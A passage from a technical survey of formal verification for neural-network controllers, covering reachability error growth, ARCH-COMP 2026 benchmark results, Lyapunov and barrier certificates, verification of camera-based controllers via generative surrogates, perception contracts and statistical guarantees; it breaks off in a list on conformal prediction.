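The simplest method stores a box after every period, and its errors can grow very quickly. Consider a system that only rotates its state by 45 degrees each period, starting from a square centered at the origin. After one period the true set is the square standing on a corner, and the smallest box around it is √2 times as wide. The next period rotates that box, and the tool has to draw a new one that is wider by another factor of √2. After 20 periods the true set has turned through 900 degrees and matches the original square, but the box is 2^10 = 1,024 times as wide. Researchers call this growth the wrapping effect. A zonotope avoids it here because rotating the generators gives the exact set.

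Boxes can also lose the connection between the state and the command. Suppose the next state is x + u and the controller computes u = −x/2, so the state halves in every period. If x lies between −1 and 1, u lies between −0.5 and 0.5. A tool that keeps only these two ranges computes a range of −1.5 to 1.5 for the next state, because it includes the pair x = 1 and u = 0.5, even though the controller gives u = −0.5 when x = 1. The computed bound grows by a factor of 1.5 in each period, so after ten periods it is about 58, while the true bound is below 0.001.

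Linear bounds on the command as a function of the state avoid most of this growth. If a verifier can prove that u is within 0.1 of −x/2, the next state is within 0.1 of x/2, so a set with radius r has a radius of at most r/2 + 0.1 one period later. Over repeated periods, this bound decreases from its starting value of 1 towards 0.2. A stabilising controller shrinks old errors, but the analysis captures this only if it tracks how the command depends on the state.

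Keeping all these dependencies would eventually take too much memory. A controller with 192 hidden neurons can add 192 error factors in each period, or 9,600 over 50 periods. Tools therefore occasionally replace the smallest generators with a box, which brings back some wrapping.

*Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) reports that this remaining box can still make an analysis fail. The paper studies a system whose damping changes smoothly between two levels, and represents the approximation errors as a box that is renewed at every step. The true reachable sets stayed small and eventually shrank to a point. But once the box was about 1 unit wide, the computed sets grew without limit, even with high-degree polynomials.

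Xie and Alanwar mainly address a different source of error, the Taylor approximation. Most tools replace a smooth function with a truncated Taylor series plus a bound on the error. The series is very accurate near the point it is built around but may not converge further away. For example, controllers use the sigmoid function of x/τ to switch smoothly between two modes, and its series around x = 0 converges only for |x| below πτ. With τ = 0.25, this limit is about 0.79, and raising the degree doesn't help beyond it. Xie and Alanwar instead use Chebyshev polynomials, which approximate the function over the whole interval. These polynomials have no such limit, though a wider interval requires a higher degree.

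They compared the Taylor and Chebyshev methods on a standard benchmark called TORA, in which a rotating weight steadies a cart on a spring. With the published initial set, the results agreed to eight digits. When they made the initial set 82 times as wide, the widths of the computed sets differed by at most 10% for the first five control periods. The Taylor set was 1.7 times as wide as the Chebyshev set after seven periods and 3.6 times as wide after nine, and in the tenth it grew so large that the analysis failed. The Chebyshev analysis completed all ten periods, but its final set was about eight times as wide as the true set. On most of the other closed loops, Chebyshev polynomials extended the largest provable initial set by only 2% to 22%, partly because of the wrapping just described. The proofs also apply to a discrete-time version of each plant and would need a further error term to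 cover its continuous motion.

### Switching between modes

A hybrid system combines continuous motion with discrete modes. VerticalCAS is an example because its last advisory determines which of nine networks runs next. If some states in the current set lead to one advisory and the rest to another, the tool has to split the set and follow each piece separately, and the pieces may split again in the next period. Tsujio, Al Faruque and Shoukry (2025) point out in *RampoNN* that a controller with k branches has k^H possible sequences over H steps. Nine advisories over ten steps give about 3.5 billion sequences, although most cannot occur from a small initial set.

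The cuts themselves can add error. A star set remains a star set when a flat boundary cuts it, because the boundary only adds a linear constraint. A piece of a zonotope is usually not a zonotope, so the tool has to enclose it in a larger zonotope.

Tsujio and colleagues reduce the number of sequences by grouping them. They compute one bound on the behaviour of each group, discard the group if the bound proves it safe, and search the remaining groups for violations. Their method applies to conventional control software and uses a neural network to model the plant.

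In VerticalCAS, the pilot can choose among up to three accelerations each second, which gives up to 59,049 sequences over ten seconds. The tools in this year's closed-loop competition, ARCH-COMP 2026, simplified the problem by analyzing only one acceleration at each step, either the middle one or the one that brings the aircraft closer together. CROWN-Reach also checked that every reachable set led to a single advisory, so it never had to split a set.

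With the middle acceleration, CORA and CROWN-Reach proved safety for two of the four initial climb rates and found violations for the other two. With the less favourable acceleration, only one climb rate was safe. A violation under any permitted choice refutes the original property, so the property is false for three of the four climb rates. For the fourth, the proofs are incomplete, because an acceleration that looks safer at first could trigger a different advisory and lead to danger later.

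### Splitting the initial set

If the computed sets grow too large, the tool can divide the initial set into smaller ones and analyse each separately. The error of a linear approximation to a smooth function is roughly proportional to the square of the set's width, so halving the width divides the error by about four. Smaller sets also leave fewer neurons unstable. The analyses are independent, so they are easy to run in parallel.

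The disadvantage is that the number of subsets grows exponentially with dimension. Halving every side of a set with n uncertain dimensions gives 2^n subsets, which is 4 for two dimensions, 64 for six and 4,096 for twelve. Each further round multiplies the number by 2^n. Xie and Alanwar split only the widest dimension each time, which requires far fewer subsets if most of the error comes from one direction. If several directions matter, the growth per round approaches a factor of 2^n again.

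The entrants in ARCH-COMP 2026 mostly chose the splits separately for each benchmark. For a double pendulum with four state variables, CROWN-Reach used 5 × 5 × 3 × 3 = 225 subsets and finished in 67 seconds, while JuliaReach used 72 subsets and took 14 minutes. For TORA with a ReLU controller, JuliaReach used 240 subsets and CROWN-Reach used 12. The number of subsets therefore depends as much on the tool's precision as on the system.

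### Results of ARCH-COMP 2026

Sasaki and colleagues report on four tools and 12 benchmarks. CORA uses polynomial zonotopes. CROWN-Reach combines CROWN's linear bounds on the network with Taylor models of the plant, and JuliaReach combines zonotopes for the network with Taylor models. The fourth, immrax, mainly uses intervals and polytopes and was tried on only a few benchmarks. The table gives some results for the other three.

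| Benchmark | State variables | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car following another car | 6 | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.5 s |
| TORA, ReLU controller | 4 | 9.0 s | 2.9 s | 66 s |
| Double pendulum, less robust controller | 4 | not proved | 67 s | 825 s |
| Navigation, standard controller | 4 | 412 s | 135 s | not proved |
| Navigation, robust controller | 4 | 2.3 s | 22 s | 7.6 s |
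| Quadrotor | 12 | 33 s | 3,466 s | smaller set only |
| CartPole | 4 | smaller set only | not proved | not proved |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | not proved | not proved | smaller set only |

None of the controllers has more than a thousand neurons, five hidden layers or 12 inputs. They are far smaller than the image classifiers that some of the same bounding techniques can handle in a single pass. The tools could settle essentially the same instances as in 2025, when *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) covered the same number of benchmarks. The most notable change was in speed, with new Taylor-model libraries reducing JuliaReach's time on the double pendulum from 40 minutes to 14.

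The quadrotor is the largest system for which any tool completed a proof. Its controller has three hidden layers of 64 neurons and updates its commands every 0.1 seconds. The aircraft must climb to an altitude between 0.94 and 1.06 and stay there, over a five-second horizon. Its three position coordinates and three velocities can each start anywhere between −0.4 and 0.4, and the other six variables start at exactly zero.

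CORA proved this in 33 seconds. CROWN-Reach split the initial set into 1,024 subsets, with eight intervals for each position coordinate and two for one velocity, and took 3,466 seconds. JuliaReach succeeded only when the six uncertain variables ranged from −0.004 to 0.004. This initial set is 100 times narrower than the original in each of the six dimensions, so covering the original would take 10^12 such sets and, at about ten seconds each, some 300,000 years on one machine.

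The other benchmark with 12 state variables, a simple airplane model, is a poor test of the tools' ability to prove properties because its specification is false. All three tools in the table found a violation within seven seconds.

CartPole, in which a cart must balance a pole, is harder than the quadrotor despite having only four state variables. The controller acts every 0.02 seconds, so the ten-second horizon contains 500 control periods, compared with 50 for the quadrotor. Between the eighth and tenth seconds, the cart's position, the pole's angle and its angular velocity must all stay within 0.001 of zero. CORA proved this in 227 seconds for an initial set with each side reduced to 40% of its original length, which leaves less than 3% of the volume. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that the frequent control steps make the computed sets more conservative.

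No tool has solved the docking benchmark, in which a spacecraft must obey a speed limit that becomes stricter as the spacecraft approaches its target. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to this nonlinear limit, but it can't be the only problem, because CORA's reachable set "explodes over time" even though the plant is linear.

The margin is also very small. At the corner of the initial set nearest the target, the spacecraft can start at a speed of 0.396, and the limit there is 0.403, so an over-approximation of 2% is enough to prevent a proof at the start. JuliaReach succeeded after the range of initial velocities was halved, which lowered the highest initial speed to 0.198.

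The navigation benchmark has two controllers trained to steer a robot around an obstacle to a goal. The standard controller learned from individual states, and the robust one from sets of states. CORA took 412 seconds and repeated splitting to verify the standard controller, and 2.3 seconds to verify the robust one. CROWN-Reach divided the initial set into 640 subsets for the standard controller and 25 for the robust one. As with image classifiers, training can affect the difficulty of a proof more than the choice of verifier does.

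The results from immrax are not directly comparable with those of the other three tools, because it models the network as updating its command continuously. For a single pendulum, the other tools proved that the controller meets its specification, whereas immrax found a run that violates it. Both results can be correct because they concern different systems, but digital controllers normally use sample and hold.

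### Certificates for unlimited time

The competition's horizons range from 0.4 seconds to 40 seconds, but an aircraft or a robot may operate for hours. A certificate is a function of the state that proves a property for unlimited time, without computing reachable sets. The best-known kind is the Lyapunov function, which Abate (2025) compares to stored energy in *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems*. A Lyapunov function is zero at the state where the system should come to rest and positive everywhere else, and it decreases along every trajectory. For the system in which x halves each period, V(x) = x² is a Lyapunov function because it falls to a quarter of its previous value each period. This proves that the state approaches zero from any starting point.

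A barrier certificate proves safety instead of stability. It is a function h that is at least zero on a set of safe states and negative outside it. In continuous time, h may decrease along a trajectory at a rate of at most α·h, for some positive constant α. This limit shrinks to zero as h does, so h never becomes negative and the system never leaves the set.

In discrete time, it is enough for the set to be an inductive invariant, like the one in the car example. Suppose the two-neuron network controls a system whose next state is

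- next x1 = 0.8·(y − 1)
- next x2 = x2/2

If a verifier proves that y lies between 0 and 2.2, the next x1 lies between −0.8 and 0.96. Every state in the square then leads to a state in the square, so a system that starts there stays there. An upper bound of 2.5 on y would not be enough, because it allows x1 to reach 1.2.

Certificates avoid the accumulation of error over time, but a verifier has to check their conditions at every state in a region, not just along the trajectories from a small initial set. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) explain how to do this with α,β-CROWN in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*. The tool accepts only boxes of inputs, while a Lyapunov function usually works only on a region with a curved boundary, such as the states where V is below some value ρ. They therefore check that each state x in a surrounding box satisfies at least one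 of two conditions:

- V(x) is at least ρ, so x lies outside the region.
- The next state is still in the box, and V falls by at least a fixed fraction in that step.

α,β-CROWN checks this by branch and bound, but it splits the box of states instead of the neurons, usually along the dimension that has the most influence on the bound. A GPU can process tens of thousands of boxes at once.

The decrease in V is especially hard to verify near the resting point. For V(x) = x², the decrease in one step is 0.75·x², which is only 0.000075 at x = 0.01, so even slightly loose bounds can have an error larger than the decrease. For continuous-time systems, Li and colleagues leave out a small region around the resting point and prove only that every trajectory from the larger region enters the small one.

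### Finding a certificate

Engineers traditionally derived certificates by hand from the physics of the system. A neural network can now serve as the certificate. Abate describes a common way to find one, which uses the cycle from the SMT section. In this cycle, the solver's counterexamples become new training data.

Li and colleagues prefer certified training, the approach described earlier for image classifiers. For a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane, it produced a model that was five times faster to verify than one trained on counterexamples alone. If training fails under either approach, the system may still be safe, since a different certificate might exist.

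The check is hard even when the certificate is piecewise linear. Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues (2026) prove in *Hyperlyve* that verifying such a neural Lyapunov function is co-NP-complete, so finding a violation is NP-complete. Their tool lists all the linear regions of the network in parallel and checks the conditions on each. It lists them more than 150 times faster than competing tools and has proved stability for some systems that other current verifiers could not handle.

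### The dimensions that certificates reach

The number of boxes tends to grow exponentially with the number of state variables, and experiments by Kong and colleagues show how quickly this becomes a problem. They train certificates for systems with random disturbances. Each certificate is at most 1 on the initial states and at least β on the unsafe states, and its expected value decreases until the system reaches its goal. The probability of reaching the goal without first entering an unsafe state is then at least 1 − 1/β, so β = 20 guarantees at least 95%. This probability is over the disturbances, and the proof covers every state in the region.

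They used the same type of system with different numbers of variables and required a probability of 95% each time:

| State variables | Boxes | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 607 | 14 seconds |
| 3 | 7,319 | 11 minutes |
| 4 | 61,228 | 71 minutes |
| 5 | 342,208 | 32 hours |

These runs used a desktop processor. A GPU might reduce the times considerably, but probably not enough to handle many more variables. The results still improved on the earlier method they compared against, which ran out of memory with three variables. When they trained the controller together with the certificate, the largest systems had three variables. One of these, a model of NASA's XV-15 tilt-rotor aircraft, took 23 hours. A version that checks only sampled states handled ten variables, but its guarantee is weaker.

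Verification scales slightly further for systems without random disturbances. The drone stability benchmark that α,β-CROWN solved completely in the network verification competition has six inputs. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) reports success on six systems with a GPU-based verifier, but notes that the computation grows rapidly with the state dimension and can become intractable.

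SMT solvers reach their limit sooner. In a test that allowed ten minutes per system, *SCORE* (2026) found that neural certificates checked by SMT solvers failed beyond two dimensions. The test systems were linear, and standard linear algebra can find a Lyapunov function for a stable linear system with hundreds of variables. The failure therefore comes from combining a neural certificate with an SMT solver, not from the difficulty of the systems.

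Reachability analysis could handle the quadrotor's 12 variables because it had to follow only a narrow set of trajectories for five seconds. A certificate for the same aircraft would have to hold over a 12-dimensional region, and a grid with ten slices per variable would contain 10^12 boxes. Adaptive splitting would need fewer boxes, but no method described here has produced a certificate with hard guarantees for a neural-network-controlled system with that many variables.

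## Cameras and other high-dimensional sensors

The quadrotor controller in the previous section reads 12 exact numbers. A controller that reads camera images is harder to verify for two reasons. A verifier needs a set of inputs, and nobody can write down the set of images that a camera might produce from a given state. The verifier also has to follow thousands of pixel values through a large network at every time step, which takes a lot of computation.

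### Which images are possible

*Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, by Cai, Fan and Bak, gives the example of a network that should recognise every image of a car five metres ahead. Such an image depends on the distance, the look of the car, the weather and the other objects on the road, and no formula covers all of these.

Robustness properties start from one recorded image and let each pixel value change by up to ε. The resulting set is a box that is easy to write down but matches real images poorly. With 3,072 pixel values, the box has 2^3072 corners, and nearly all of them are the original image plus a speckle pattern that no lens would produce. Fog and glare change many pixels together and by a lot. If low sun brightens an image by 20% of the scale, the result lies far outside a box with ε = 8/255, which is about 3%. A new object in the scene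 also takes the image outside the box. Katz and colleagues make the same objection to pixel noise on runway images, since it leaves out changes such as different lighting and skid marks.

The two-neuron network can illustrate the difference. Suppose that x1 and x2 are the brightness of two pixels, that the physical state is a single number s between −1 and 1, and that the camera always produces

- x1 = s/2 + e
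- x2 = s

where e is a lighting effect between −0.1 and 0.1. The possible images form a thin strip across the square. On this strip y is at most 1.6, at s = 1 and e = 0.1, whereas on the whole square it reaches 2. The property y ≤ 1.7 therefore holds for every image this camera can produce. A verifier that receives the whole square as its input set will still refute it, with a counterexample such as (1, 1), which the camera never produces.

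This toy camera has a formula. A real one does not, so researchers train a network to stand in for it.

### A generative network in place of the camera

Katz and colleagues did this for the taxiing aircraft with a conditional generative adversarial network (GAN). One network, the generator, produces an image for a given state, and a second network learns to distinguish the generated images from the originals. Training continues until the second network can no longer reliably tell them apart. The generator's four inputs are the aircraft's distance from the centreline, its heading error, and two latent variables that account for everything else that changes the image. Here that was mainly the aircraft's position along the runway, which determines how much of a painted centreline dash is in view. The 10,000 training images came from the flight simulator X-Plane 11 and covered 200 metres of one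 runway.

The verification then works as follows:

1. Join the generator to the perception network. The combined network takes four numbers, and the 128 pixel values become one of its internal layers.
2. Divide the states into 128 × 128 = 16,384 cells.
3. For each cell, find the smallest and largest steering angle over all its states and all values of the latent variables, using branch and bound.
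4. Use the equations of motion to find every cell the aircraft could reach next, and repeat.

Katz and colleagues proved that the aircraft stays on the runway from any position on it if the initial heading error is reasonably small. If it starts within 10 metres of the centreline and 10 degrees of the right heading, it reaches a small region around the centre within 16 seconds and stays there. The analysis was inconclusive for states in which the aircraft is near the edge and pointing outwards, when it probably has no time to turn.

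The verifier also influenced the choice of images. Most verification tools could not handle the original convolutional generator, so Katz and colleagues trained a simpler network, with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, to imitate it. They found that the generator produced flawed images when a latent variable was close to −1 or 1, the ends of its training range, so they restricted both variables to between −0.8 and 0.8.

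### Errors within a step and between steps

The sets computed in this first analysis were much larger than necessary, and Cai, Fan and Bak identified two causes. Within each step, the method kept separate ranges for the state and the steering angle, which lost the dependence of one on the other. Between steps, it rounded each reachable set outwards to whole cells. They reduced the first error by analysing the generator, the controller and the equations of motion as one function, and the second by chaining several steps into one larger network and rounding only at the end. On the taxiing system, the first change alone shrank the final set around the centreline from 661 cells to 383, and adding the second, with two steps chained, shrank it to 240.

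Rounding caused far more error in their second system, the car that has to brake for an obstacle. They divided distances up to 60 metres and speeds up to 30 metres per second into 10,000 cells, and the controller acts every 0.05 seconds. In the slowest cells, the car moves at most 15 millimetres per step, but that is enough for the computed set to overlap the next cell, which is 0.6 metres long. The following step starts from that whole cell, so after about 100 steps the computed set reaches the obstacle, even if the car started 60 metres away and was hardly moving.

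With single steps, the method therefore proved no cell safe. Chaining two steps proved 384 cells safe, and chaining three proved 2,669. Simulations found collisions from another 3,463 cells, leaving 3,868 undecided. Longer chains made the network too large to analyse. Running the controller 10 times a second instead of 20 cut the undecided share from 38.7% to 7.4%, because the car moves further between roundings. The slower controller was much easier to verify but a little worse, with slightly more unsafe cells.

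Akinwande and colleagues have since settled every cell of the original 20-per-second version with the same generator, proving 6,536 cells safe and finding a collision from each of the other 3,464. More than half of the proofs relied on backward analysis, which starts from the collision states and computes which earlier states could lead to them. If the forward reachable set at some intermediate step contains none of those earlier states, the car is safe.

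The large number of unsafe cells is mostly due to the car's limited braking. At full braking, the modelled car slows by 7.93 metres per second every second, so stopping from 30 metres per second takes about 57 metres. No controller could stop in time from nearly a third of the states in the grid.

The complete analysis took 1,043 GPU-hours for a system with two state variables, small grayscale images and a horizon of about 12 seconds. Nearly all of that time went into the cells that the earlier method had left undecided.

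### World models with and without latent variables

A GAN's latent variables have no direct physical meaning, so a proof for all values between −0.8 and 0.8 covers no identifiable range of weather or lighting. Akinwande and colleagues replaced the GAN with a world model, a network that learns to generate a system's sensor observations. Its latent variables are physical quantities such as lighting, so the proof covers a stated range of conditions.

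Their model for colour images has 29,000 parameters, compared with 3.86 million for the GAN in the same benchmark, and still reproduces the scene better. On images it had not been trained on, it scored 0.823 on a standard measure of structural similarity, where identical images score 1, and the GAN scored 0.489. In 550 GPU-hours, they used this model to prove 4,677 of the 10,000 cells safe and found collisions from 3,498. Nearly all of the remaining cells were still unanalysed, and their estimate for the whole grid was about 3,600 GPU-hours. The analysis is difficult partly because it lets the lighting change arbitrarily at every step, 20 times a second. This is sound, but it includes sequences of images that no real drive would produce.

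They also had to replace the benchmark's perception network, which uses attention, with a convolutional one. In about ten GPU-hours, their procedure proved 120 cells safe with the convolutional network and only 10 with an attention network of the original size. But the attention network misjudged the distance by 0.17 metres on average, against 0.38 metres for the convolutional one. As with certified training, the network that was easier to verify was also less accurate.

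In *Deterministic World Models for Verification of Closed-loop Vision-based Systems*, Geng, Zhou and colleagues (2025) removed the latent variables, so that each state produces exactly one image. The images have 96 × 96 grey pixels. The world model has about 31,000 parameters, and the controller that reads its images has about 37,000. Training penalises differences between the generated and original images, and between the controller's actions on the two. On MountainCar, a standard test in which a car has to climb a hill, the penalty on action differences reduced the average deviation between closed-loop trajectories with the model and with the original images from 3.05% to 0.07% of the state range.

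However, putting too much weight on the second penalty increased the image error up to tenfold while the trajectories stayed accurate. The model had therefore learned to suit one controller instead of imitating the camera.

The deterministic model gave bounds on the safety margin that were 1.9 to 69 times narrower than those from a GAN. The comparison somewhat favours the deterministic model, because its proof covers one image per state and the GAN's covers many. Geng and colleagues argue that latent variables without a physical meaning loosen the bounds for no benefit. Akinwande and colleagues object that a deterministic model leaves out the environmental variation that makes the problem hard. Both arguments seem right, and both are reasons to use physical latent variables wherever the designer can list the conditions that matter. For a fixed indoor camera under constant light, the deterministic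 model may be enough.

### Choosing where to split

Replacing the camera with an image generator reduces the number of inputs to a handful, but the verifier still has to bound the generated images, which adds over-approximation. Geng and colleagues found that the generator and the controller together accounted for 67% to 78% of the over-approximation on average, depending on the system, and the equations of motion accounted for the rest. The generator and controller's share was highest for large initial sets, because a wide range of states produces a wide range of images.

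The usual remedy is to split the initial set, and the difficulty is to choose the dimension. Their method, action-guided splitting, does the following when the bounds on a set are too loose:

1. For each state variable, cut the set in half along that variable.
2. Simulate the system from the centre of each half.
3. Add up the differences between the controller's actions along the two trajectories.
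4. Split along the variable with the largest total.

In CartPole, for example, the initial velocity of the cart barely affects whether the pole stays up, but it changes where the cart appears in later images, which widens the range of images and therefore of actions. A rule based on the safety property alone almost never splits the velocity, and it left 63% of the initial set undecided, compared with 8% for action-guided splitting.

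No bound, however tight, can prove a set safe if it contains both safe and unsafe states. When a set seems to contain both, the method predicts the boundary between them from 1,000 simulations and tries to split the set there. A poor prediction wastes time but cannot cause a false proof.

The table compares action-guided splitting with always splitting the widest dimension. Each percentage is the share of the initial set still undecided when time ran out.

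| System | Dimensions | Time limit | Widest dimension | Action-guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MountainCar | 2 | 400 s | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Pendulum | 2 | 400 s | 12.6% | 4.3% |
| CartPole | 4 | 800 s | 17.9% | 8.2% |
| Braking car | 4 | 800 s | 76.4% | 55.6% |

These runs used an ordinary processor, and a GPU would probably reduce the undecided shares. But the horizon was only 20 steps, which is 0.4 seconds for CartPole, whereas the closed-loop competition requires ten seconds for a controller that reads the exact state. Two of the braking car's four dimensions are brake constants that the analysis treats as uncertain but that do not change during the run.

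### How far the surrogate is from the camera

All these proofs concern a surrogate system, in which a trained network replaces the camera and generates the images. To extend a proof to the real system, engineers would need a bound on how far real images can differ from the generated ones.

In the two-pixel camera, changing each pixel by at most r changes y by at most 2r. If such a limit kept every real image within r of some image on the strip, y would be at most 1.6 + 2r, so r = 0.05 would be small enough to prove y ≤ 1.7. But if glare occasionally raises x1 to 0.8 when s = 1, then y = 1.8, and the proof for the strip doesn't cover this case.

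No one has established such a limit for a real camera. Katz and colleagues came closest to measuring it directly. For each training image, they used a verifier to find the nearest image that the generator could produce for the same state. This exposed a failed generator that could produce only images of the runway between the centreline dashes. But the test used the generator's training images, so it could not detect conditions missing from them.

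Akinwande et al. and Geng et al. used separate test images, which is a better check, but they reported average errors. A small average does not rule out a large error on some image. Akinwande et al. acknowledge that no formal guarantee relates their surrogate to the camera. An earlier version of the paper on deterministic world models bounded the deviation between trajectories statistically, but the version with action-guided splitting leaves this step to future work.

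There is a second gap, between simulated and real images. The runway images came from the flight simulator X-Plane and the driving images from the simulator CARLA, so even a surrogate that matched its training source perfectly would only reproduce a simulator's images.

These gaps matter less for counterexamples than for proofs. If the analysis finds a collision using generated images, engineers can repeat the run in the original simulator or on a test track to see whether the collision still happens. They can't check a proof this way, because they would have to try every state and condition.

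### Geometric sensor models

Geometry sometimes provides the formula that a generative network has to learn. In a pinhole camera, a point at a distance Z ahead and X to the side appears f·X/Z pixels from the centre of the image, where f is the focal length in pixels. With f = 500, a lane marking 2 metres to the side and 10 metres ahead appears 100 pixels from the centre. If the distance ahead could be anywhere from 9.9 to 10.1 metres, the marking appears between about 99 and 101 pixels from the centre. A verifier can use such ranges without any training data.

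The formula gives the marking's position, but not its colour, its wear or the shadow across it. Geng and colleagues consider geometric models workable only in highly structured scenes, such as a marked lane or a runway. Laser range sensors have a similar problem. A simple model traces each ray to the nearest surface, but Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025) point out in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* that such models do not capture effects like reflected rays.

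### Three competition benchmarks

The network verification competition includes several perception problems, which show how large an input set current tools can handle. Each involves a single pass through a network, without a control loop. The table gives the 2025 results that Kaulen and colleagues report for α,β-CROWN on three of these problems.

| Benchmark | What varies | Input dimension | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
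|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaRoom | position or angle of the camera | 5,376 pixel values | 94 | 5 | 1 |
| YOLO | every pixel, within a limit | 8,112 pixel values | 61 | 0 | 11 |
| LinearizeNN | aircraft state and latent variables | 4 | 59 | 1 | 0 |

MetaRoom uses a geometric model built from scans of rooms, stored as dense clouds of points, to compute the image for any camera position. The network must keep recognising an object, out of 20 types, while the camera moves forwards or backwards or turns. The movements are tiny, such as 0.00001 metres or 0.00025 degrees. If each proof covers 0.00001 metres either side of a point, covering one metre of travel would take 50,000 proofs for one object, in one direction and with no rotation.

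Part of the reason may be how the benchmark describes the images. Only one number varies, the camera's position or its angle, so the possible images form a curve. The file gives only the lowest and highest value of each pixel along that curve, and these ranges define a box with 5,376 dimensions. Most images in the box match no camera position or angle. The surrogate methods avoid this problem by making the image generator part of the network.

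The YOLO benchmark is a reduced version of YOLOv2, a network that finds objects in an image and draws boxes around them. The α,β-CROWN team replaced most of the network with a much smaller one and used colour images of 52 × 52 pixels. The network outputs 845 boxes, five for each cell of a 13 × 13 grid. A property holds if at least one box still identifies the object with enough confidence after any permitted change to the pixels. Proving this does not rule out false detections, which could make a car brake unnecessarily.

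Among the other tools, NeuralSAT proved 52 of the 72 properties and PyRAT proved 40. NNV reported 71, though some of these may come from its probabilistic method. No tool found a counterexample, so the competition had no way to detect a false proof on this benchmark.

LinearizeNN takes its network from Katz and colleagues' taxiing system, with the generator and the controller joined. Each property requires the output to stay within a given margin of a linear function over a small region of inputs. Once a verifier has proved this, a reachability tool can use the linear function plus an error term in place of the network. Five verifiers settled all 60 instances. SobolBox did too, although it relies on sampling and does not prove its answers, which suggests that problems with four inputs are easy to explore.

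A related benchmark joins a generator of driving images to a network that estimates the distance to the car ahead. Some of its networks have 68 million parameters, but only five inputs vary, each within a small range. Three verifiers solved all 21 instances. A benchmark from Collins Aerospace, by contrast, has 1.2 million inputs. α,β-CROWN and PyRAT solved all six instances by finding counterexamples, so the results do not show whether a proof is possible at that size.

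### Perception contracts

Another approach leaves the images out of the proof. It treats the camera and its perception network as a single sensor that reports the state with bounded error, and verifies the rest of the system for every error within that bound. The proof for the car in a crosswind already did this by assuming that the position sensor errs by at most 0.25.

*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) describes a perception contract as a replacement for the perception module that meets two conditions:

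- It over-approximates the module, so that its set of possible estimates contains the real estimate, at least for some part of the environment.
- With the contract in place of the module, the closed loop still keeps the state inside a chosen safe set.

Researchers have built such contracts from data for lane keeping and automated landing, and used them to prove, for instance, that a car stays in its lane.

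For the taxiing aircraft, the steering angle in degrees is −0.74 times the estimated distance from the centreline in metres, minus 0.44 times the estimated heading error in degrees. Suppose that a contract limits the errors in these estimates to 0.5 metres and 2 degrees. The steering angle is then wrong by at most

0.74 × 0.5 + 0.44 × 2 = 1.25 degrees

A reachability tool only has to analyse two state variables and a steering disturbance of up to 1.25 degrees, however many pixels the camera has. If the disturbance stayed at its limit, the aircraft would settle about 1.7 metres from the centreline, well within the runway's 10 metres.

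*Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2025) takes the same approach for general controllers. It checks that the system stays safe when both the perception error and the physical disturbance take their worst permitted values at every moment. This is sound but can be pessimistic, because it lets the error jump from one extreme to the other between readings, while a real perception network often makes similar errors on successive images.

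A contract can also work in the opposite direction, taking an estimate and returning a set that should contain the true value. *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (2023) applies such an inverse contract to a quadcopter that has to land on a pad whose position it can only estimate. The controller can then allow for every position in the set. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* uses such sets at run time and chooses each action for the riskiest state in the current set.

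The limit on the error is the weak point of all these methods. A network verifier cannot supply it, because the claim "the error is below 0.5 metres for every real image" raises the specification problem again. *Safe Output Feedback Motion Planning from Images* (2022) starts with the largest error on the training images and adds a buffer for the states in between, based on how quickly the error can change as the state changes. The resulting limit holds only near the training data, so the controller has to keep the system there.

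*Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control* (2019) gives conditions under which the controller does so. The argument looks circular, but a simplified version shows why it can work. Let E be the largest perception error during a run, and suppose that

- the controller keeps the state within a distance E of the training data
- the error is at most 0.2 plus half the distance to the training data

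Then E ≤ 0.2 + 0.5·E, so E ≤ 0.4. If the error grew as fast as the distance or faster, the inequality would give no limit, and a small error could push the system into states where the network performs even worse. The second assumption still depends on conditions staying as they were when the engineers collected the data, because fog can increase the error without moving the system away from the training states.

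Contracts also suit estimation better than detection, because an estimate of distance can be slightly wrong, whereas overlooking a pedestrian is an error that no small limit covers. For estimates, a single error limit for all states is often looser than necessary, since an image may blur at high speed but be sharp at low speed. Geng, Waite and colleagues divide the states into regions and set a separate limit for each. They estimate these limits statistically, so the safety guarantee holds with a stated probability rather than in every case.

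## Statistical guarantees: what they replace and what they leave out

The perception contracts in the previous section need a limit on the error of a camera and its network, which engineers in practice estimate from samples. No sample can establish a claim about every image, so statistical methods make a weaker claim, called a coverage guarantee. For example, they show that y ≤ 2.2 for at least 99.9% of inputs drawn from a stated distribution, rather than for every input in the square. The guarantee usually comes with a confidence level, because an unlucky sample can be misleading.

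A statistical method only has to run the system, so it can treat the camera, the network and the physics together as a black box. The number of runs depends on the coverage and confidence the engineer wants, and need not grow with the number of neurons or pixels.

### Trials without a failure

If a system fails on a fraction p of the draws from some distribution, the probability that n independent draws all succeed is (1 − p)^n. When p is above 3/n, this probability is below about 5%, since e^−3 ≈ 0.05. After n trials without a failure, an engineer can therefore state with 95% confidence that p is at most about 3/n. For confidence level 1 − δ, bounding the failure rate by p takes about ln(1/δ)/p trials without a failure. Raising the confidence from 95% to 99.9999999% therefore takes only about seven times as many trials, while lowering the bound by a factor of ten takes ten times as many.

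For the two-neuron network, if 3,000 random points from the square all satisfy y ≤ 2.2, we can conclude with 95% confidence that the property holds on at least 99.9% of the square. The same test can pass a false property. The claim y ≤ 1.999 is false, but only 0.025% of the square violates it, so 3,000 random points miss every violation 47% of the time. The conclusion that the claim holds on at least 99.9% of the square would still be correct, but a complete verifier would return a counterexample.

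### Conformal prediction

Counting successes tests a limit that the engineer has chosen in advance. Conformal prediction finds the limit from the data:

1. Choose a score that measures how bad a run is, such as the largest perception error.
2. Compute the score for n calibration runs and sort the results.
3. Take the score with rank ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, counting from the smallest, as the limit.

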